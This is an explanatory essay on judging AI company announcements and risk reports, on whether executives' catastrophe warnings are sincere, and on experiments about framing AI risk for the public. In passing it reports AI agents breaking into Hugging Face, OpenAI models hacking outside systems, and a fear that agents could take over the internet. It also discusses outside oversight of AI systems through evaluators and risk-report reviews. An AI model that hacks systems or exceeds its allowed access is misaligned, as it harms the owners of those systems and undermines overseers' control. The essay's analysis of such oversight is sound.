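Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from weighing most of METR's best evidence for themselves. METR was free to say that the redactions existed and to publish its broad conclusions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details were commercially sensitive. METR said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards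 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) uses a simple extrapolation from METR's findings to suggest that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but readers can't check that extrapolation against most of the underlying evidence.

### Four kinds of fault, and no error rate

| Announcement | Who or what checked it | What held | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean for about 45%, human readers for some others | All but three manuscripts so far | A sign error; partial disclosure of how the model produced them |
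| OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof | A computer and five experts | The proof | Missing credit |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Epoch AI and British government testers | The leap in exploiting flaws | Possible exaggeration about finding flaws |
| Anthropic on the enzyme system | Mestre and other biologists | The DNA pattern, whose function is unknown | Disputed: exaggeration about Claude's independence; missing credit |
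| Anthropic's August risk report | METR | The conclusion that catastrophic risk was low | Understatement; late and partial disclosure |

The sign error is an ordinary mistake, and OpenAI handled it well. Exaggeration and understatement can both mislead, but readers who know about them can allow for them. Failing to credit people's work can also exaggerate how independent an AI system is. For AGI risk, the most serious fault is probably late or partial disclosure, because it can hide the others. Without METR's access, the understatement in the August report might never have become public.

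These five announcements can't show how common faults are in AI announcements, because they were included only after outsiders checked them and found something to write about. Suppose companies make 200 announcements in a year and 10 are faulty. If journalists report all 10 faulty ones but check and write about only 2 of the sound ones, a reader who relies on the news will see faults in 10 out of 12, or 83%, when the true rate is 5%. News coverage could also understate the rate, because faults in unchecked announcements go unnoticed.

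The five cases also can't be used to rank the companies. Three are Anthropic's and none is Google's or Meta's, partly because Anthropic published a risk report and gave METR access. When a company publishes no risk report, outsiders have none to check for understatement. Estimating an error rate would require drawing announcements at random from a full list and checking them all to the same standard.

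### What a reader can check

If a company announces next spring that its new model "outperforms expert pharmacists", Ruth can't rerun the test, but she can find out who ran it. If only the company did, the result may still be right, as Anthropic's result about exploiting flaws was, but it deserves less weight until somebody else confirms it. Reviews described as "independent" can also be less independent than they sound. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The company removed nothing, but if it had used its veto, readers might never have heard of the review.

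Ruth would also want to know what the model was tested on, because a model that passes a written exam may do much worse with a customer who can't remember which tablets he takes. One of the hacking tests in Epoch AI's index switches off standard security protections, so a high score on it doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected bank. METR's finding was about well-specified tasks, which don't include deciding what research is worth doing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports in its summary that the company is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, while Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures could be right, because people can finish their own tasks much sooner and still have to wait for a training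 run.

Ruth can often find out in a minute or two what was withheld. METR puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reviews. Other useful details are how many attempts failed, what people did to help, and whether anyone outside the company can use the model. An announcement that leaves these out may still be true, but she has less reason to be impressed by it.

It also helps to wait before judging an announcement. Within a week, readers would have heard about OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts and the doubts about Claude's enzyme discovery, though Epoch AI's review of Mythos took about nine weeks. Waiting is less useful for judging how fast AI is improving. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models just over 16 weeks after the date its conclusions applied to, and it estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles in about that time.

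Ruth could not have learned from careful reading alone that Anthropic privately thought it might have passed a factor of 2. She could learn it only because Anthropic let METR see the private report and then publish what it found.

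## Are the companies' warnings of catastrophe sincere, or a way to sell?

In September 2026, people who build frontier AI said more prominently than ever that it might kill everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so many people suspected the warnings were a sales technique. Nobody can directly test what an executive believes, but the evidence so far suggests that most of those who gave the warnings believe them, and that the warnings may help their companies anyway. Neither point is much evidence about whether the danger is real.

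### From a petition in July to a second essay in November

The warnings had been building over the summer. In late July, Sam Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition of the same month, which said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Early in September, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was speeding into a frightening phase that people might not be able to control, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

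On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing stunt". If anything, he thought, executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and he had heard the same people express fear in private. He also said Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible developer (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*).

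Two senior colleagues supported him within hours. Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be.

Coxon said little that was new, but he reached far more people than earlier critics. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike had when he resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024. On 11 September Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition". He said many safety researchers feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place (ABC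 News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026)).

The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which he took as a warning about what more capable agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet.

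Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
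- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei did not propose to stop training new models. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Amodei had also said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and paddo concluded from this that the two men had never really disputed the facts.

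President Trump was less sympathetic. On 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", and said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. His adviser David Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them "to agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting an antitrust waiver so that they could form a cartel, and an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said the alarm was "becoming a panic".

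On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the agreement was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as though the job were done.

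When *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared in November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei now outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and create a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He still thought stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable.

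### Belief, benefit and truth

Arguments about these events tend to conflate three questions: whether the speakers believe what they say, whether they gain by saying it, and whether it is true.

People who warn that AI could kill everyone may or may not believe it, and they may gain or lose by saying it. An executive might have lost sleep over the risk for ten years and also be admired by investors for her candour. A marketing director might think the risk is nonsense but repeat the warning because it makes the product sound powerful. A researcher might believe it and resign, losing his shares. The founder of a small company might not believe it, copy his rivals' warnings anyway, and lose his biggest customer, a hospital that believes him. Any of these warnings could turn out to be true or false, because a speaker's motives don't affect how a superintelligence would behave.

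People who stand to gain from warning of catastrophe have a reason to feign concern, and people who work on frontier models every day may know something that others don't. But these are only weak evidence of whether the warnings are true, because sincere experts are often wrong and a warning made to sell something can still be true.

People on the same side of the argument may also be answering different questions. Sacks disputes that the danger is real. Many critics of the companies mainly say that the warnings are profitable, and some think the people giving them are entirely sincere.

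### The sceptics' case

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a technology's advertised power for granted and so helps to advertise it. He was mostly criticising academics and journalists. A critic who writes that Facebook can steer what anyone thinks, for example, is repeating what a Facebook salesman might tell advertisers. Someone who says that AI could end civilisation likewise assumes that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful.

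*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) applies this to Coxon and Amodei. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that companies worth so much have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with your work emails. He notes that the open letter of March 2023 was much like Coxon's posts, and that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since then. He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying.

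The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a broader version of this argument in 2025. It traced the term AGI to 1997 and argued that companies revived it in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. In its view, the promise of AGI helps companies keep attracting investment and draws attention away from the flaws of existing systems, which AGI will supposedly not have. It argued that warnings of extinction often have the same effect, because they also make AI seem all-powerful and encourage the United States to race China to build it. The institute compared this with the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, partly out of fear of Japan, spent about a billion dollars on a military AI programme that failed.

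Part of that argument is now outdated. The institute called the models of the time shallow and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, but AI has since proved major mathematical theorems. The institute's point about investment doesn't depend on the technology being weak, because people can also oversell something that works.

The advertising theory does not easily explain why a company would say that it might lose control of its product. Customers want power they can direct, and carmakers do not advertise that their brakes may fail. OpenAI could show how powerful its models are by publishing mathematics, without frightening anybody. Investors, however, might pay more for a share of something world-changing even if it is dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured this, but now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers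 could compare the share price before and after each new warning.

Companies can also profit from fear through regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Suppose a new law requires every frontier developer to spend $50 million a year on testing. That would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but a quarter from a challenger earning $200 million. The established company might welcome the law despite the cost. Amodei's proposals would mostly spare small companies, since they apply to the most capable models, but they could still burden a new company trying to reach the frontier, which is the kind of rival Anthropic would like to keep out.

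Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, makes the strongest case of this kind in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei is sincere, though he won't say the same of Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei's worry comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because they would make its rivals adopt tests and audits that it already carries out.

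That pattern fits both explanations. A company that thought its safety practices were the best would want everyone to adopt them, and so would a company that wanted to burden its competitors. To tell the two apart, we would have to look for rules that Anthropic supports even though they would hurt it.

Karpf's criticism of the embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks have to admit supervisors, and the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills who earn several times as much, and might well apply to join them. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before both companies collapsed. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting.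 METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic, which answers part of the objection, but it still depends on Anthropic for access.

Other sceptics attack the warning itself. Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction by presenting its founders as geniuses whose creations are beyond everyone else's understanding. He suspects that the founders have come to believe this myth themselves. He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The industry may have spread the story, but it didn't invent it. Ball himself mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, gave similar warnings years ago.

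Gary Marcus titled his reply *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. Someone could agree with that and still think AI very dangerous. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and later asked the Senate to regulate AI. Richard Seymour has made a sceptical case from the left in *Jacobin*, so doubts about the warnings are not confined to people who want AI companies left alone.

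### What the sales explanation leaves out

Several people now accused of inventing the danger for profit were talking about it before they had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei points to safety research he did in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. The paper he cites, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, deals mostly with accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it shows an early interest in safety more than a fear of extinction.

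An early belief is good evidence that someone didn't invent it for this year's share sale, but weaker evidence that it was disinterested. In 2015 Altman was already one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI used concern about AI to recruit researchers. People who thought AI would change everything, for good or ill, were also the most likely to start AI companies, so we should expect the leaders of those companies to hold such beliefs whether or not the beliefs are correct.

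Some people have also made sacrifices to speak out. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. He was giving up his stake in Anthropic, so a stunt to raise its value would have been an odd way for him to make money. He may gain in other ways, such as through fame or a job with a campaign group, but he could hardly have counted on that when he posted. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

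Scientists outside the companies share some of the fear. Yoshua Bengio is the most prominent, and more than half of the AI researchers in the November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This makes the warnings very hard to explain as company marketing. But these people's opinions are not all independent, because they read the same papers and many of them know one another.

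Coxon's remark that executives sound calmer in public than in private also counts against the sales explanation, because if fear sold AI, companies should be exaggerating it. The public record supports him only partly. In January Amodei warned readers against "doomerism", which for him included thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, but Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of existential risks. A sceptic could reply that moderate fear is the most profitable, since it impresses investors without making Congress shut the companies down. The sceptic may be right, but this theory is hard to test because it can explain both loud and quiet warnings.

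Hubinger's statement is the hardest to read as advertising. A company might want people to think its product is powerful, but it gains nothing obvious when an employee says it has no plan for controlling the next one. VandeHei and Allen, who had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, found them increasingly frightened but conceded that the warnings are vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

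All this supports the claim that AI is dangerous much more than the claim that usually follows it, that a careful company must stay at the front of AI development. People inside Anthropic have a strong reason to want the second claim to be true, since it justifies their jobs. Coxon accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Ruth could do the same, doubting an executive's conclusion without assuming that he is pretending to be afraid.

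### How far should an interested warning move a listener?

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe, and then hears someone say that it does. How much she should change her mind depends on how likely that person would be to say so if the danger were real, compared with if it weren't. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to Ruth. An independent scientist with nothing to gain would warn her in 80 of the 100 dangerous worlds and in 90 of the 900 safe ones. She would therefore hear his warning in 170 worlds, and the danger would be real in 80 of those, or 47%.

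Now suppose the speaker is an executive who would gain from giving a warning whether or not the danger is real. He would warn her in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 540 of the safe ones. She would hear a warning in 630 worlds, and the danger is real in only 90 of those.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Ruth's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scientist | 80% | 10% | 47% |
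| Executive who gains either way | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Salesman who always warns | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The executive's warning should raise Ruth's estimate slightly, from 10% to 14%. Even the salesman's warning should leave her estimate at 10% rather than lower it. A motive for saying something is a reason to give the statement less weight, but people often mistake it for evidence of the opposite.

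Ruth would learn more if an executive with so much to gain from a warning said nothing. He would stay silent in 10 dangerous worlds and 360 safe ones, so her estimate should fall to about 3%. She should also discount reassurance from Jensen Huang and Trump, for the same reason. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and Trump treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy, so each might well call the fears exaggerated whether or not they were.

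The number of people giving a warning can also mislead her. If ten executives like this one all warned her, her estimate should rise to over 86% if each had judged the evidence separately. But it should stay close to 14% if they had all read the same internal memo and owned shares in the same company, because together they would count for little more than one warning. The 1,171 signatures on the July petition fall somewhere between these two cases, since the signatories work for competing companies and many have seen different models, but they share a profession and its assumptions.

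Resignations need similar care. Suppose frontier developers employ 10,000 people, and one in a thousand would eventually resign in public alarm even if there were no danger. Ruth should then expect ten such resignations regardless, so she would learn almost nothing about the danger from the first one, which gets the headlines, however sincere the person is. If a hundred people resigned, she would have much better reason to worry.

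### Conduct that would tell the explanations apart

For better evidence than words, Ruth can look for actions that someone would take if they believed the warnings but avoid if they were only selling. Signing the White House agreement doesn't qualify, because the agreement carries no penalty and Nvidia signed it even though its chief executive, Huang, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero.

Delaying a share sale costs a company more, and Altman said OpenAI would put off its own until it could "make confident safety decisions". He had already told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety and not business pressure must set the company's pace. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay may not have left it short of money. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale,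 and the Associated Press called the November offering the biggest ever.

That counts against Anthropic by Karpf's test, though perhaps not as much as he thinks. An executive who sincerely believed that only a careful company could make AGI safe would also want to raise as much money as possible. Selling the shares suggests that Amodei doesn't think the danger outweighs everything else, but he has never claimed that it does, and we can't tell from the sale whether he is afraid.

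How companies treat warnings in private is more revealing. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House agreement that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Large companies receive many internal warnings, and the one that proves right always looks obvious in hindsight. Still, one would expect leaders who were as worried as they said to take such warnings more seriously than most. Musk's sincerity is open to similar doubt, because he signed the 2023 pause letter the same month he incorporated xAI.

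Giving outsiders real power would be a stronger sign of sincerity. Anthropic can currently end its evaluators' access whenever it likes, though it did let METR publish criticism of the August risk report. If the law required embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, Anthropic could no longer remove them after an unfavorable report.

Support for binding rules is evidence of sincerity only if the rules would hurt the company that supports them. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want one mild federal law that replaced stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei asked for nearly the opposite in November. He wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. That last point also answers Sacks's complaint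 that the companies wanted approval to replace liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points. He adds that liability isn't enough on its own, which is plainly right in the extreme case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Of Amodei's proposals, the speed limit on self-improvement looks like the most expensive for Anthropic, because its business depends heavily on producing better models. But a limit that applied to everyone would also tend to keep the companies in their current positions, and by Karpf's account Anthropic was ahead. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may make companies more willing to accept the plan, but it also makes their acceptance weaker evidence that they fear a catastrophe.

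Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that it sometimes had less choice than it seems. Anthropic gives up little by publishing an essay in favour of strict laws. If Congress comes to vote on a speed limit, the amendments that Anthropic's lobbyists ask for will be better evidence of what the company believes than either of Amodei's essays, especially if a rival has overtaken it by then.

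## Which ways of explaining the risk change what people think and do?

People who want the public to act on AGI risk disagree about how to explain it. Some talk about extinction because that is what they fear most, while others think that starting with the effects on jobs or children would persuade more people. Experiments give the second group some support, but most record only what people say just after reading a message. Very few record what people do later or whether they understand the danger better.

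### Why warnings of extinction may not sink in

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction meet three psychological obstacles, one of which is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore catch people's attention but fail to hold it.

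People also misjudge exponential growth. If a patch of lilies doubles in size every day and covers a pond on day 30, it covers only about 3% of the pond on day 25, when few people would see a reason to hurry. A forecast that AI will go from useful assistant to superintelligence within a few years can seem absurd for the same reason.

The last obstacle is that people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. Ruth can imagine her son failing to find work, but she can picture an AI takeover only from films.

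Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrow these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Some evidence doesn't fit these ideas well. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made readers rate AI as more capable of causing it, which is not what we would expect if people simply pushed the thought away. YouGov's respondents expected AI to be hardly any better at most professional work in ten years, which is less progress than someone who mistook exponential growth for steady growth would expect.

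Nuclear war is also a problem for the theory. It too threatens mass death, yet the 1983 film *The Day After* influenced both opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war did not seem remote in 1983, because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. This is a good reply, but it relies entirely on the personal connection obstacle. If fear of death were enough to make people reject a message, they should have rejected the film.

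Research on other topics gives some support to the idea of a personal connection. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, one about science funding and one about satellites. People were randomly assigned to write a story with an AI that knew details about them, read an expert's story, or do a comparison writing task, with a target of 300 people per group. The personalised stories made distant policy risks feel closer. Nobody seems to have tried this with AGI risk.

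### The evidence for starting with jobs and children

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI suicide", however, jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

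They then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well, and their results varied least from one message to another. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

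This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether any of them works. If extinction comes last in Ruth's answers, all 18 messages might still persuade her to write to her representative, with the ones about jobs persuading her most, or none of them might persuade her to do anything.

The test also relies on people knowing what would motivate them, and they may not. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. But when researchers tested messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

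Jobs may be a weaker theme than their first-place ranking suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had already concluded that the public should be mobilised and wanted to find out how. They take the danger seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But organisations that plan campaigns around everyday harms have a reason to welcome a test that supports their plans.

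### Before and after an evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote it, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might grasp human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

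*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. For the main question, people estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Kestin and Soares adapted this question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. They also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

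The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by a single step on the scale, from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, so it could rise only a little, and it reached 96%. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

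| How much they had heard about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' 20% is only two people. The rest of the pattern is clearer, but it has at least two possible explanations. Newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or they may have been more willing to give the answer the speaker seemed to want. Respondents also reported their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known beforehand.

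People who chose to spend an evening on this subject, and who stayed to answer twice, gave somewhat higher estimates at the end. Without a control group, the results can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments, from social pressure or from answering the same question again. They are also little evidence of how Ruth would respond, since she would not have gone. Soares, who wants superintelligence banned, was studying the effect of his own talk. The organisers could have learned more by randomly choosing half the applicants to come a week later and surveying everyone before the second event. That would also have shown whether the change lasted a week.

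### What randomised tests have found

The largest randomised test is about jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement in which an invented politician said AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or no statement.

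Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also raised by 12.1 points the share who gave job losses as a reason.

The researchers then asked whether people would sign an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on the subject. Among people who had read no statement, 45% said they would. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, had made more people want politicians to act, but it did not significantly change the share willing to sign a petition themselves. The other two statements lowered that share by about three points.

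About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. This was only about a quarter of the original sample, so they could have missed an effect of two or three points, but most of the 6.7-point effect had probably disappeared.

The most relevant test of extinction as a theme comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to start with everyday harms, reports that the lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026 to measure how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of 100 suggests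 that the lab scaled the other scores to it, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

The essay gives no effect in percentage points and doesn't say whether any effect lasted. It also misreports Trippenbach and colleagues' third obstacle as the lack of a victim to rescue, when they wrote about the lack of a personal connection. These problems are reasons for some caution about the lab's exact numbers, but its result is still worth taking seriously. When it applied for funding for this research, the lab warned that messages that work in an experiment might not work in real campaigns (Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*).

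In a much smaller test, Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. The texts covered experts' warnings, the way AI systems can take goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. The story raised concern the most on average (1.88 on Wilson's scale) and the text about literal goals the least (1.24), but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, people rated their own change, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives.

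Telling people that the danger is close doesn't seem to be enough to alarm them. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague told randomly assigned groups that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The group given the earliest date was not significantly more alarmed than the others, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

A real incident may persuade people more than a date does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people recorded their reactions while listening to a script. In July, the script supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the executives with the story of the break-in at Hugging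 Face, which most participants had never heard of, and many were horrified. This was not a randomised test, and the August script also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Even so, the change in reactions suggests that conservatives' doubts had a lot to do with who was giving the warning.

### Six ways to frame the danger

Framing the risk as misuse has had less testing. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of several stories was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports, so a vivid story doesn't always have to be true to be compelling.

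Sources conflict on whether messages should appeal to distrust of companies. *UK Compass*, which tested five policy messages in Britain, found that the strongest ones named who was responsible and what they were choosing to do. But FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. The two may have different aims, since a message could make people angry with a company without helping them understand how to design AI better.

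| Framing | Does it change opinions? | Does it change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Makes readers think AI more capable of causing it (Hoes and Gilardi); least compelling of six themes (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Low willingness to act in Social Change Lab's trial; evidence on actual behaviour missing |
| Loss of control | Promising in focus groups (Engagious) and in a tiny pilot (Wilson) | Evidence missing |
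| Misuse | Moderately compelling as weapons of mass destruction (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Evidence missing |
| Jobs | Most compelling of six themes; raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, with no difference found two months later (Battiston and colleagues) | No increase in willingness to sign a petition; evidence on actual behaviour missing |
| Children | Consistently compelling (Trippenbach and colleagues); randomised evidence missing | Evidence missing |
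| Distrust of companies | Conflicting advice (*UK Compass* and FrameWorks Institute) | Evidence missing |

No single randomised test has compared all six framings with each other and with a control group that reads nothing, so the rows are not a ranking. Environmental harm, which did best in Britain, isn't among the six, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include it in their themes either.

### Moving people without informing them

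Suppose a campaign tells Ruth that AI could take her son's first job, and she writes to her representative. The campaign has succeeded in getting her to act, but she still imagines a dangerous AI as an angry chatbot. If Congress responds by funding job retraining, that won't address the risk of people losing control of AI.

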